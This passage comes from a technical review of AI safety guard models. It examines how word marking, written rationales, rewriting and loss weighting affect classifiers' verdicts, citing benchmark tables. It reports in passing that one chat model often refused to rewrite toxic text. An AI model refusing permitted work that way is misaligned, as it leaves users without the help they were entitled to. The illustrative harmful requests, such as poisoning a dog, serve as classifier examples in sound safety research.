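where a and b are numbers that the model learns along with everything else. For a given V, the best value of a² is V itself, which makes the first term equal to one half whatever the size of V. The same holds for W and b. A long prompt with many words to label therefore can't drown out the verdict, as a long rationale can when it shares one average with it.

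Both losses also include an adjustment for words that usually appear in one kind of context. If a word has u unsafe uses and h harmless uses in the training data, its skew is s = |u − h|/(u + h). When the word's label matches its usual one, training multiplies its loss by

1 + s(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability the model gives the correct label and γ is a constant. Otherwise s is set to 0. Suppose "kill" has 90 unsafe uses and 10 harmless ones, so s is 0.8, and take γ as 2. If the model gives "kill" only a 30% chance of being unsafe in "How to kill someone?", the penalty rises by 39%. If it wrongly marks "kill" in the question about a computer process, the penalty does not rise at all. Prompts get a similar adjustment. The labels still depend on context, but the adjustment makes it costlier to miss a typical keyword than to flag a harmless use of it.

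### Separating the verdict from the marks

LEG's developers also trained the same encoders on each task alone, which shows how joint training affects each output. The table gives F1 for the single-task model and then for LEG, averaged over three runs, at 86 million and 304 million parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Verdict, 86M | Verdict, 304M | Marked words, 86M | Marked words, 304M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
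| Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 | 87.4 → 86.6 | 87.4 → 87.5 | 64.1 → 77.0 | 69.5 → 79.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | WildGuard | 75.0 → 75.6 | 76.7 → 79.0 | 58.3 → 60.4 | 62.0 → 66.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | 57.1 → 67.6 | 61.2 → 70.0 | 50.7 → 59.8 | 57.2 → 63.2 |
| WildGuard | Aegis 2.0 | 81.1 → 82.1 | 81.5 → 81.6 | 66.9 → 74.3 | 70.9 → 76.9 |
| WildGuard | WildGuard | 87.2 → 86.9 | 87.1 → 87.7 | 67.2 → 73.2 | 70.4 → 75.8 |
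| WildGuard | ToxicChat | 57.9 → 55.3 | 59.3 → 61.7 | 50.5 → 58.9 | 55.5 → 61.6 |
| ToxicChat | Aegis 2.0 | 72.8 → 78.6 | 75.8 → 78.0 | 45.7 → 45.9 | 52.0 → 52.8 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuard | 65.1 → 66.7 | 66.3 → 67.5 | 46.3 → 33.8 | 47.9 → 38.1 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 76.6 → 68.7 | 74.5 → 78.6 | 38.6 → 60.6 | 45.5 → 66.0 |

Joint training improved the larger model's verdicts by an average of 2.4 points, with gains in all nine comparisons, while the smaller model's verdicts improved in only five. Both models gained an average of 2.8 points on unfamiliar data, but on familiar data the larger model gained 1.6 points and the smaller one lost 3.0. Ross and colleagues had similarly found that written rationales usually helped the larger model in a family more, or hurt it less.

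The smaller model's drop in performance on familiar data came mostly from ToxicChat, where fewer than 7% of prompts are unsafe. LEG caught 89.5% of the unsafe prompts, but only 54% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. Raising the threshold brought its F1 up to 75, close to the single-task model's score at the default threshold. Some of the other changes on ToxicChat may also come from a shift in how readily the guard flags prompts. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate would settle this, but the developers don't report it.

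The single-task model also appears to lack LEG's adjustment for skewed words, which depends on word labels. In an ablation, the developers removed that adjustment and trained LEG with the ordinary loss for both tasks. The larger LEG model then beat the single-task model in six of nine comparisons, by an average of 1.2 points. Most of that margin came from the comparison that trained on Aegis 2.0 and tested on ToxicChat. These are single runs, but they suggest that learning to mark words explains only about half of the larger model's gain.

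Another experiment varied how many training prompts had word labels, from 20% of the training set to all that were available. On Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard, the F1 of the smaller model's verdicts changed by less than a point, with no upward trend, while its word marking improved. On ToxicChat, its verdict F1 rose from 68.2 to 70.4, but the standard deviation between LEG's training runs on that dataset was about 2 points.

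Learning the verdict improved the marks much more, by about 6 points on average at both sizes, although it made them far worse when a model trained on ToxicChat marked WildGuard prompts. Part of the improvement may come from additional data, since LEG's encoder also learned from prompts that had a verdict but no word labels. *ProBel* (2026) reported different results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to detect propaganda. Training only on marked passages weakened the verdicts. Training on all five of its tasks together preserved them, but the model marked passages slightly less well than specialized models did.

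### Listing phrases after an argument

ARBITER, the 8-billion-parameter guard model by Islam and colleagues, generates its marks as text. It writes two opposing arguments of up to 24 tokens each, weighs them in up to 40 tokens, and states which side wins. It then returns a label and a list of exact phrases from the prompt.

Suppose an output has 88 tokens of reasoning, 30 of phrases and formatting, one for the winner and one for the label. With the usual loss, the winner and the label make up 2 of 120 terms, or 1.7%. ARBITER's loss averages each part of the output separately and gives the averages these weights:

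- 1 for the label and 1 for the phrases
- 0.5 for the winner
- 0.1 for the reasoning and 0.1 for the formatting
- 0.2 for an added term that pulls the model's internal state while it weighs the arguments towards its state for the correct argument and, on unsafe prompts, for the phrases

If every part had the same average loss, the winner and the label would now supply 1.5 of 2.9, or 52%.

The next table shows F1 averaged over the nine combinations of training and test data. "One-sided" reasoning means an ordinary rationale without the two opposing arguments.

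| Reasoning | Loss | Verdict | Marked phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Usual | 78.3 | 68.9 |
| One-sided | Usual | 69.7 | 61.5 |
| One-sided | By component | 78.9 | 69.5 |
| Both sides | Usual | 73.4 | 65.3 |
| Both sides | By component | 79.9 | 70.7 |

Changing the loss raised the verdict score by 9.2 points for one-sided reasoning and 6.5 for two-sided reasoning. The two-sided guard still averaged 79.1 without the added term for internal states, so most of its gain came from the rest of the new loss. This is good evidence that dilution makes verdicts worse when the output is long. With the new loss, the two reasoning models scored only 0.6 and 1.6 points above the model without reasoning, which was trained with the usual loss.

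Islam and colleagues also varied one weight at a time on Aegis 2.0, starting with all weights at 1. Reducing the label's weight to 0.05 left F1 at about 88. This is only weak evidence against the idea that dilution matters, because the winner repeats the verdict, and the two agreed in 99.5% of the outputs checked. With the winner's weight still at 1, the model was still trained heavily on the verdict. A proper test would reduce both weights together.

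Every version of ARBITER learned to list phrases, so the experiments can't show whether the list improves the verdict. The closest evidence is that the verdict's F1 stayed between 88.1 and 88.6 as the phrase weight varied from 0.05 to 1.

### Whether marking teaches keyword spotting

A model trained on people's highlights can easily learn to detect particular words without regard to how they are used. In *HateXplain*, the three most frequently highlighted content words in hate speech appeared in 30% of all hateful posts. For offensive posts the figure was 47%. Most of these words were slurs or insults, but they also included a word for Muslims and the word "white". Such a model may flag someone who quotes an insult in order to object to it.

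Safety models face the same difficulty. The message "My neighbour wrote 'I'll poison that dog'. Whom should I tell?" contains a threat but asks for help. But the original message about the dog asks for something harmful in ordinary words, and "quiet for good" is alarming only as a whole phrase.

Classifiers can come to rely on keywords even without marked words in their training data. *HateCheck* (2020) tested hate speech detectors, including two commercial ones, on cases written to expose specific weaknesses. The detectors were too sensitive to particular words and did poorly on counterspeech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs. The question here is whether training on marked words makes this reliance on keywords worse.

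The best test compares LEG with its single-task counterpart on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts, many with alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones. The table gives percentages for the single-task model first, then LEG. The recall figures are calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates.

| Trained on | Size | Harmless prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
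| Aegis 2.0 | 86M | 38.8 → 40.0 | 91.0 → 90.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 304M | 33.6 → 22.0 | 86.0 → 81.5 |
| WildGuard | 86M | 5.6 → 5.6 | 82.5 → 80.0 |
| WildGuard | 304M | 6.4 → 1.6 | 85.0 → 88.5 |
| ToxicChat | 86M | 12.4 → 6.8 | 58.5 → 62.0 |
| ToxicChat | 304M | 12.4 → 11.2 | 61.0 → 71.5 |

In three of the six comparisons, LEG flagged fewer harmless prompts and caught more unsafe ones. The larger model trained on Aegis 2.0 also raised fewer false alarms but missed more unsafe prompts, and the smaller models trained on Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard did slightly worse overall. Word-level training therefore did not generally make LEG flag prompts just for containing certain words, even though its loss encourages that. A likely reason is that LEG also learns labels for the words in safe prompts, so its training includes examples of "kill" marked harmless as well as unsafe. The training data mattered more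 than the marked words, since models trained on Aegis 2.0 flagged far more harmless prompts than those trained on WildGuard, with or without marked words.

ARBITER, trained on WildGuard, flagged 4.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts and caught 97% of the unsafe ones. It lists no phrases for safe prompts, so comparing it with a version trained without phrases would be especially informative, but Islam and colleagues did not train one. Neither guard's developers report testing it on quotation or counterspeech.

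Both teams also removed the marked words to see whether the verdict depended on them. For the larger LEG trained and tested on Aegis 2.0, hiding the word marked unsafe with the highest confidence lowered F1 from 87.8 to 66.1, and hiding three lowered it to 37.8. On WildGuard, the same steps lowered F1 from 88.0 to 83.9 and then 77.7. Deleting all of ARBITER's phrases lowered its average probability of "unsafe" from 0.99 to 0.19 on Aegis 2.0 and to 0.56 on WildGuard.

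The developers conclude that the marks are faithful, meaning they show what the verdict depends on. But the test can't distinguish understanding from keyword spotting. Without "hack" and "steal personal data", the example request is no longer clearly harmful, so even a guard that understood it perfectly should change its verdict. Neither test includes a control that removes the same number of unmarked words.

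Marking is harder when a request is harmful but its individual words are not. Among the 14 kinds of unsafe request in WildGuard, the smaller LEG's marks were worst for copyright violations, with an F1 of 47.7, although its verdicts on them scored 87.3. When the developers removed four kinds of request from the training data, the verdict score for copyright fell to 62.2, while the scores for violence, fraud and disinformation changed by 1.3 points or less. A request to reproduce a novel contains few words that a guard could have learned to flag from other kinds of harm. The developers did not run this test on the single-task model, so it is unknown whether learning to mark words made the drop larger or smaller.

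## Learning to rewrite unsafe text

A request to reproduce a whole novel contains no obviously unsafe words for a safety model to mark, but changing "reproduce" to "summarize" makes it acceptable. Learning to make such edits might also help the model recognize which requests need them.

No published study appears to have compared a guard trained to give verdicts and rewrites with an otherwise identical guard trained to give only verdicts. The available evidence is indirect and comes from models that find and fix software bugs, models that remove insults from social media posts, and experiments that use rewritten texts as training examples.

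### What one edit can teach

The message about the neighbour's dog becomes harmless when three words change.

| Verdict | Message |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I mix into its food to keep it quiet for good? |
| Safe | My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I say to its owner to keep it quiet for good? |

A simple classifier could give each word a weight, add up the weights of the different words in a message, and convert the total into a probability that the message is unsafe. All the weights start at 0, so both messages get a probability of 0.5. With a step size of 1, training once on the pair adds 0.5 to the weight of every word in the unsafe message and subtracts 0.5 from the weight of every word in the safe one. The changes cancel out for words that appear in both, such as "dog" and "quiet". "Mix", "into" and "food" end up at +0.5, and "say"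 and "owner" at −0.5. Training on the unsafe message alone would also have raised the weights of "dog" and "barks" to +0.5, making them count as signs of harm.

However, this pair also teaches the classifier to flag anyone who wants to mix something into a dog's food. Another pair can correct that. "My dog has worms. What can I mix into its food to get rid of the worms for good?" is safe, but it becomes unsafe if "get rid of the worms" changes to "get rid of the dog". The simple classifier can't tell the two versions apart because they contain the same set of words, so a model has to work out what the owner wants to get rid of.

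A developer can use such pairs in two ways. One is to add both messages to the training set with their verdicts. The other is to train the guard to write the safe message when given the unsafe one. To do this, the guard has to find the part that needs changing and write a harmless replacement.

### Rewriting without judging

Like long rationales, rewrites take many tokens, so they can reduce the verdict's share of the loss. *HazardAuditor* (2026) describes a training method that corrects for the length of a guard's rationales, and the same correction could apply to rewrites. But much of a minimal rewrite is also copied from the original. In the safe message about the neighbour's dog, 16 of the 19 words are copied, and learning to copy them teaches a guard nothing about harm.

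A model can also become good at rewriting without learning to recognize harm. Detoxification means turning offensive text into neutral text with the same meaning. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a detoxification competition in which every input contained toxic language, so the systems never had to decide whether a text was toxic. The competition also counted only explicit toxicity, such as obscene words, and not sarcasm or coded hate speech. A system could do well by replacing swear words, which wouldn't help it recognize a politely worded request for poison as harmful.

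Systems that repair unsafe text often use a separate component to decide when to repair it. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a rewriting model with 3.7 billion parameters and a classifier that controls when rewriting happens. *SafeRI* (2026) repairs an assistant's reply as the assistant writes it. One component learns to recognize the point just before the reply turns risky, and another learns to continue from there with a phrase such as "I should stop here", followed by safe text. If the classifier and the rewriter share no parameters, learning to rewrite can't affect the classifier's judgments.

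### Finding and fixing bugs

The closest thing to a direct test comes from software. In *Detect-Localize-Repair*, Bui, Wang and Hoi (2022) trained CodeT5, a 220-million-parameter code model, to decide whether a function has a bug, mark the faulty lines and write the corrected function. These tasks correspond to a guard's verdict, localization and rewrite. Bui and colleagues trained the model on all three tasks together, using the sum of their losses, and also on each task alone.

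The data came from corrections programmers made to real projects. The code before each correction served as the buggy example, and the code after it as the clean one. Many of these are minimal pairs, such as a Java example in which the correction only changes `>=` to `<=`. The table shows how well each version of the model detected bugs, in percent. The version trained only to repair is counted as judging code buggy if it proposes a correction.

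| Trained to | Java: F1 | Java: false positives | Python: F1 | Python: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 59.3 | 34.3 | 52.9 | 46.5 |
| Repair | 50.9 | 40.3 | 52.9 | 46.5 |
| Detect, localize and repair | 63.5 | 31.2 | 54.8 | 43.2 |

Joint training raised F1 by 4.2 points on Java and lowered the false-positive rate, so the gain didn't come just from flagging more code. The detection-only version was also trained on the code before and after each correction, so the improvement seems to come from learning to produce the extra outputs rather than from seeing the pairs.

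Bui and colleagues did not train a version on detection and localization without repair, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from repair. The Python result is also doubtful because the detection-only and repair-only versions have identical scores to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows.

Even after joint training, the model could judge a function clean and then rewrite it as if it had a bug. Bui and colleagues suggest making repair depend on the verdict. A safety model with the same fault might approve a harmless message and then offer the user a "safer" version.

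### Learning from patches without writing them

In *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a model, VulLLM, to detect security flaws in code. They treated the lines that a correction deleted as vulnerable and trained VulLLM to identify them. They also trained it to write explanations of each flaw that GPT-4 had generated. GPT-4 was given the flaw's public description and the vulnerable lines so that it could check its answer. VulLLM doesn't write the corrected code, so the study tests what a model can learn from the information in a rewrite.

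The version in the table uses a 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model. Du and colleagues trained it with and without the two extra tasks, and with and without randomly renaming 10% of the variables and other named items in the code. The renaming was meant to stop the model from relying on the conventions of particular projects. The scores are average F1 on two datasets that were also used in training and four that were not.

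| Extra tasks | Renaming | Familiar datasets | Unfamiliar datasets | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.1 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| No | Yes | 66.6 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| Yes | No | 67.0 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 71.3 | 64.2 | 66.5 |

Du and colleagues emphasize the 6.2-point gain from the extra tasks when the code includes renamed items. But renaming had worsened the model without the extra tasks. Without renaming, the extra tasks added only 1.1 points overall, 1.6 on unfamiliar data and none on familiar data. The code for the extra tasks also came from another collection, so some of the benefit may come from seeing more code.

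The main version used 694 examples of the extra tasks. Increasing this to 2,138 raised the overall average by 0.4 points but lowered F1 on one of the familiar datasets from 71.0 to 68.7. Du and colleagues had to let the model read longer passages to fit the extra examples, and this change may also have affected the scores. A later study, *On the Effectiveness of Instruction-Tuning Local LLMs for Identifying Software Vulnerabilities* (2025), says that VulLLM's accuracy still drops significantly on data unlike its training data.

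Results for code may not carry over to guards. A programmer's correction usually shows what was wrong, and tests can often confirm that it works. But there are many ways to make a request about a dog harmless, and some change what the writer was asking for.

### Explaining an insult before removing it

*DetoxLLM* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) studies rewriting and explanation together. Every input is toxic, so the models don't judge whether text is toxic. The experiment therefore tests whether explaining helps a model rewrite, but not whether rewriting helps it judge.

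Khondaker and colleagues trained some models to rewrite a toxic text immediately and others to explain first why it was toxic. They trained further versions with Hsieh and colleagues' method, which teaches explaining and rewriting as separate tasks. ChatGPT wrote the explanations and most of the toxic or non-toxic counterparts used in training. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that a classifier labeled non-toxic, followed by the rewrites' similarity in meaning to the originals on a scale of 0 to 100.

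| Model | Rewrite only | Explain, then rewrite | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 75.4 / 54.3 | 74.1 / 40.6 | 68.3 / 77.0 |
| BART-base | 83.0 / 52.2 | 87.3 / 38.1 | 85.8 / 68.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.0 / 55.7 | 95.9 / 58.1 | – |

Explaining first helped the 7-billion-parameter Llama remove toxicity without reducing this measure of similarity, although another measure fell from 91.8 to 88.2. The two smaller models kept much less of the original meaning when they explained first and much more when they learned the tasks separately. Hsieh and colleagues' small models also labeled more accurately when they learned rationales as a separate task.

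A rewriter can easily score well on one measure while failing at the task, as other models in the study did. The chat version of Llama 2 produced non-toxic text 97.9% of the time, but its similarity score was only 20.5 because it often refused to rewrite the text. ParaDetox, an earlier system, had a similarity score of 82.2 but left about a third of the texts toxic. Khondaker and colleagues note that the rewrites ParaDetox learned from often just delete the strong words.

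Some texts, such as a plain statement of hatred for a group, can't be made harmless without changing what they mean. DetoxLLM rewrites these anyway and relies on a separate model to warn the user that the meaning has changed. That model was 82.7% accurate at distinguishing texts that people could detoxify from those they couldn't. The need for it shows that a model can write a fluent, harmless replacement without detecting that the message itself was harmful.

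### One model that judges, criticizes and revises

At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained each model to summarize some aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, describe a flaw and write an improved version. For example, one summary said that a story about "king Steve" took place in a medieval kingdom. The critique corrected the setting to a video game, and the revision added a mention of Minecraft.

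Saunders and colleagues didn't train a comparison model only to judge, so they can't show whether learning to revise improves a model's judgments. They did find that larger models could improve their own summaries, while smaller ones improved theirs little or not at all. Small models did especially badly when they had to revise every summary and couldn't use their own judgment to keep the original. A small guard model may therefore be too poor at rewriting to gain much from learning it.

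They also compared how well a model could judge an answer with how well it could explain what was wrong with it. The model wrote two answers to the same question. In one test, the model chose which answer to keep. In the other, it criticized both answers, and people kept the one whose problems they judged less serious. For summaries, the model's own judgment chose better answers, by about the same margin in models of every size. For addition and reading comprehension, where a program checked the criticisms, using the criticisms to choose worked better.

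A model can detect that a summary is poor without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognize the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to have flaws. If so, training the same model to criticize and revise did not remove this spurious correlation.

### Rewrites as training examples

The evidence is more direct when developers use rewrites as labelled examples, known as counterfactually augmented data. Someone edits a text just enough to change its correct label, and the classifier trains on both versions without having to write anything itself.

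Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested this by comparing hate speech and sexism classifiers trained partly on edited texts with ones trained only on original posts. Edited texts made up about half of the hate speech training set. A quarter of the sexism training set consisted of sexist posts that people had edited to make them acceptable.

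Two kinds of test data came from outside the training sources. One was real posts that mention gender or a group such as Muslims, and the other was HateCheck, the set of cases written to expose weaknesses in hate speech detectors. The table shows how BERT's percentages changed when its training included edited texts. The F1 score is the average of the scores for harmful and harmless texts.

| Task | Test | F1 | Harmful texts caught | False positives |
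|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Posts that mention groups | 60 → 65 | 56 → 76 | 36 → 43 |
| Hate speech | HateCheck | 67 → 88 | 65 → 87 | 24 → 8 |
| Sexism | Posts that mention gender | 57 → 65 | 36 → 67 | 16 → 37 |
| Sexism | HateCheck cases about women | 49 → 53 | 43 → 59 | 32 → 49 |

F1 rose in all four tests, but false positives increased in three. On the HateCheck cases about women, the share of harmful texts caught and the share of harmless texts flagged rose by about the same amount, so the classifier may simply have become more likely to flag any text. In the two tests on real posts, the gain in harmful texts caught was larger than the rise in false positives. A simpler classifier that used only word frequencies also had a higher F1 and more false positives in every test.

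The increase in false alarms matters because people also use these words to describe their own lives or report abuse. The increase probably depends on what the editors changed. Suppose an editor turns "Women can't drive" into "Some people can't drive". Both versions contain "can't drive", so a classifier that compares them learns to treat the word "women" as the sign of sexism. This correctly separates the two sentences but leads the classifier to flag harmless posts about women.

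Sen and colleagues tested this by separating edits to gender or identity words from other edits, such as adding a negation. Training on edits to identity words produced especially high false-positive rates on HateCheck, for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, training on a mixture of edits reduced false positives without lowering F1. The full hate speech data contained such a mixture, and 55% of its edits changed words that express feelings. This may explain why the classifier learned to accept sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" and produced fewer false positives on HateCheck.

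A guard that learns to write edits could pick up the same bias if its training examples usually make posts acceptable by deleting a group's name. Developers could reduce that risk by including examples that remove the attack but keep the name.

*CompanionSafe* (2026) trains a guard on pairs of conversations with AI companions. The developers find the assistant's first offending reply in each harmful conversation. They label the conversation through that reply unsafe and the conversation through the previous assistant reply safe. This shows the guard where the harm begins without anyone writing a replacement reply. But the unsafe version in each pair is always longer, which could teach the guard to associate length with harm.

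### Reconstructing a text to judge it

LLaDA-Guard, the guard in *Safety Reconstructed*, reaches its verdict by reconstructing the text under each label. It uses a masked diffusion model, which hides some of the words in a text and predicts them from the words on both sides. If x is the text, its score is

s = log P(x | unsafe) − log P(x | safe)

A positive score means the text is more probable under the unsafe label. Suppose that, in the message about the neighbour's dog, "good" is four times as probable under the unsafe label, "mix" is 1.5 times as probable, and every other word is equally probable under both. The message is then six times as probable under the unsafe label, so s = log 6 ≈ 1.79. If safe and unsafe messages are equally common, the probability that this one is unsafe is 6/7, or about 86%.

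This score is a likelihood ratio. Neyman and Pearson showed that if the probabilities were exact, no other test would catch more unsafe texts at the same false-positive rate. LLaDA-Guard can only estimate these probabilities. By default, it hides a random 15% of the text three times under each label and averages the results, which takes more computation than predicting a single verdict.

To judge an assistant's reply, the guard reconstructs only the reply and leaves the user's prompt visible. This makes the verdict depend more on the reply. The developers paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. The share hardly changed for two other guards, which use separate instructions for prompts and replies.

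The developers also compared reconstruction with ordinary verdict prediction, using the same trained weights for both. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Test set | Predict the verdict | Reconstruct the text |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat prompts | 75.7 | 77.6 |
| OpenAI moderation prompts | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| XSTest prompts | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| BeaverTails replies | 73.4 | 82.2 |
| XSTest replies | 85.1 | 92.8 |
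| Mean | 79.2 | 83.3 |

(The published ablation gives a mean of 86.0 for reconstruction, but the paper's main results and its stated differences imply 83.3.)

Reconstruction did better on every test set, especially on replies. This comparison changes only how the finished model is used, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, although the developers say it does. They had trained the model to score texts by reconstruction, not to predict the verdict as a word, so the ordinary method was at a disadvantage. A fairer test would train a second copy of the base model to predict verdicts from the same 40,000 examples.

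LLaDA-Guard rewrites unsafe prompts without having been trained on harmless alternatives, so its results are not evidence about learning to rewrite. It hides the words that contribute most to the unsafe score, then fills the gaps as if the text were safe. With the largest number of edits allowed, another guard model, Qwen3Guard, classified the rewrites as acceptable for 99% of unsafe XSTest prompts but only 17% of those in OpenAI's moderation data.

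These figures measure whether rewrites are safe, not whether they keep the user's meaning. For example, LLaDA-Guard rewrote a request for the best ways to cause the end of the world as a request for the best ways to "understand the concept of the universe".

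## New policies, languages and media

ThinkGuard and Alderete and colleagues' guard both gained more from rationales on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. Other developers have tested guards on material further from their training data, such as policies that contradict what the guard learned, new languages, and messages that combine text with pictures or sound. These tests provide the strongest evidence that rationales improve verdicts. But some of the improvement comes from having the guard write a rationale during use, and several of the comparisons vary other things besides the rationales.

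### One message under two policies

A company may want a guard to enforce its own rules, such as a ban on tax advice. It writes the policy in ordinary language, and the guard reads the policy along with each message. Suppose that a veterinary clinic and a comedy club write these policies:

- Clinic: Staff may ask about doses of animal medicines. Block requests for insults.
- Comedy club: Writers may ask for insults. Block questions about doses, except for medicines sold without a prescription.

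| Message | Clinic | Comedy club |
|---|---|---|
| What dose of sedative would keep a 20-kilo dog asleep on a two-hour drive? | Allowed | Blocked |
| Write an insult for a rude customer. | Blocked | Allowed |

A guard that has only learned how harmful each message is gives each message the same verdict under both policies, so it gets two of the four cases wrong. A guard also fails if it adds a score for the message to a score for the strictness of the policy and blocks any total above zero. Let d and i be the scores for the dose and the insult, and c and w the scores for the clinic and the club. The two allowed cases require d + c < 0 and i + w < 0, so d + i + c + w must be negative. The two blocked cases require d + w > 0 and i + c > 0, so the same sum must also be positive, which is impossible. To get all four cases right, the guard has to work out how each rule applies to each message.

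At the comedy club, judging the question about the sedative takes several steps. It asks for a dose, so the second rule applies. That rule has an exception for medicines sold without a prescription, but dog sedatives normally need one, so the guard should block the message. If the writer had asked about worming tablets from a supermarket, the exception would have applied and the guard should have allowed the message. A language model may be able to work through these steps internally, but writing them out could make the task easier.

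### NVIDIA's comparison

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien of NVIDIA trained Llama-3.1-8B on WildGuard's data, either with labels alone or with reasoning before the labels. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning after seeing the correct labels, and the researchers removed rambling or repetitive examples and those that mentioned the labels.

The guard's prompt lists harm categories. To test new policies, the researchers supplied different rules there, without further training. They used two sets of policies, DynaGuardrail and CoSA. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, attempts to hijack the model, and bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA has five settings in which ordinary safety rules may not apply, including games, legal work and film. In an example from the paper, the policy describes a game that allows violence, so the guard should accept the message "I want to see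 blood".

On ordinary safety tests, the reasoning guard's average F1 was 84.1 and the label-only guard's was 83.2. This small gap is compatible with LeanGuard's later null result on standard benchmarks. The two guards were also close on DynaGuardrail, at 87.6 and 87.1. But on CoSA, the reasoning guard scored 88.2 and the label-only guard 81.8. The original Llama, with no guard training, had scored 82.2, so training on WildGuard's labels alone had not helped with these policies.

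The largest gain on CoSA was in the game setting, where F1 rose from 72.0 to 86.5. These tests seem small. In the language-learning setting, most versions of the guard scored exactly 94.4, 97.3 or 100, which would fit a set with only about 18 messages that break the policy. A few verdicts could change a score by several points. The researchers ran each finished guard four times, but they don't report how much the results would vary if they trained it again.

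They also repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and say that the same trends held. The trends did hold on ordinary safety tests, where the score rose by 2.3 points, but the average over the new policies rose only from 83.1 to 83.4. Reasoning raised the score on CoSA by 1.9 points and lowered it on DynaGuardrail by 1.4. F1 on the ban on tax advice fell from 87.4 to 74.5.

### A guard that can turn its reasoning off

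The NVIDIA researchers also trained guards that can answer with reasoning or with only a label. Half of the training examples had reasoning and half had only labels, and a marker in the prompt set which kind of output the guard gave. The results for these guards and the label-only guard fill three of the four cells in the table, which compares training and use with and without reasoning. The scores are average F1.

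| Model | Test | Trained on labels only | Trained on both, reasoning off | Trained on both, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Ordinary safety | 83.2 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Llama 8B | DynaGuardrail | 87.1 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| Llama 8B | CoSA | 81.8 | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| Gemma 4B | Ordinary safety | 80.7 | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 4B | DynaGuardrail | 84.4 | 86.5 | 82.9 |
| Gemma 4B | CoSA | 81.8 | 79.7 | 84.2 |

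On ordinary safety tests, Llama gained 1.5 points from training on rationales and nothing more from writing them. On CoSA, writing rationales accounted for most of Llama's gain and all of Gemma's, since training on rationales lowered Gemma's score when it gave only labels. Writing rationales made both models worse on DynaGuardrail. The researchers attribute the small gains there to overlap with the harm categories used in training.

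The paper recommends leaving reasoning off while the policy stays the same and turning it on for a new one. The Llama results support this advice for policies like CoSA's, but an operator with a different kind of policy, such as a ban on tax advice, should first test the model with reasoning on and off.

Shortening the reasoning had a similar effect to turning it off. The original rationales averaged 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens. When the researchers trained Llama on one-sentence summaries of about 15 tokens, it still scored 84.1 on ordinary safety and 87.6 on DynaGuardrail, but its CoSA score fell from 88.2 to 83.7. The label-only guard took 0.019 seconds per message. One sentence of reasoning added 35% to that time, and full reasoning added 171%.

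### How many examples each guard needed

With 5,000 training examples, the reasoning guard did as well on ordinary safety tests as it did with WildGuard's full set of about 87,000. The researchers drew four random samples of each smaller size. Average F1 was 74.6 with 500 examples, 78.0 with 1,000, 82.8 with 2,500 and 84.0 with 5,000.

More passes through a small training set could make up for much of the missing data. A guard trained on 500 examples for 50 passes scored 82.8 on ordinary safety and 86.0 on CoSA. It handled CoSA's policies better than the label-only guard trained on the full set.

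The paper concludes that guards need fewer examples when they learn from reasoning. But the researchers trained the label-only guard only on the full set, so their experiment can't show how much worse it would have been with 5,000 examples. Gains from label-only training may also level off early, since LeanGuard lost less than 2 points when trained on a quarter of its data. Fewer examples can also still provide as much supervision, because at 300 tokens each, 5,000 rationales contain 1.5 million tokens of text from a much larger model.

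DeepSeek-R1's rationales might pass on its knowledge of games, courts and publishing as well as a way of reasoning. The researchers could have separated the two by training another guard on rationales that the 8B Llama wrote itself. Islam and colleagues used self-written reasoning for ARBITER, which beat a model without reasoning in five of six out-of-domain comparisons. ARBITER's different training loss may explain some of that advantage, but the result suggests that a model may improve somewhat on unfamiliar data without a stronger teacher.

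Training on varied instructions also helps. The NVIDIA researchers added 1,080 conversations, each with instructions about which topics the assistant may discuss, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning for these too. The additional training raised the CoSA score of the guard trained on 5,000 examples from 86.2 to 90.9. This 4.7-point gain is slightly larger than the guard's original lead over the label-only model, which was not trained on the extra conversations.

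Practice with written policies may not help a model apply very different ones. *UniGuard* (2026) describes adding written policies to the training data of a 0.6-billion-parameter guard model. The model's score rose from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test from the same source as those policies, but improved only slightly on two other tests.

### Decisions with several steps

Written reasoning should help most when a decision has intermediate steps, as factoring a large number does. Policies with many rules can test this prediction. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynaBench, a test built from 543 conversations, with policies of up to 91 rules. None of these rules appear in the training data. In some conversations, the guard must connect facts from several turns. In others, it must count. One rule, for instance, requires transferring a customer to a person once the customer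 has said "representative" four times, but not before.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 40,000 examples with policies of this kind. They also tested it on WildGuard, whose harm categories that training did not include. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Labels only | 53.2 | 75.9 |
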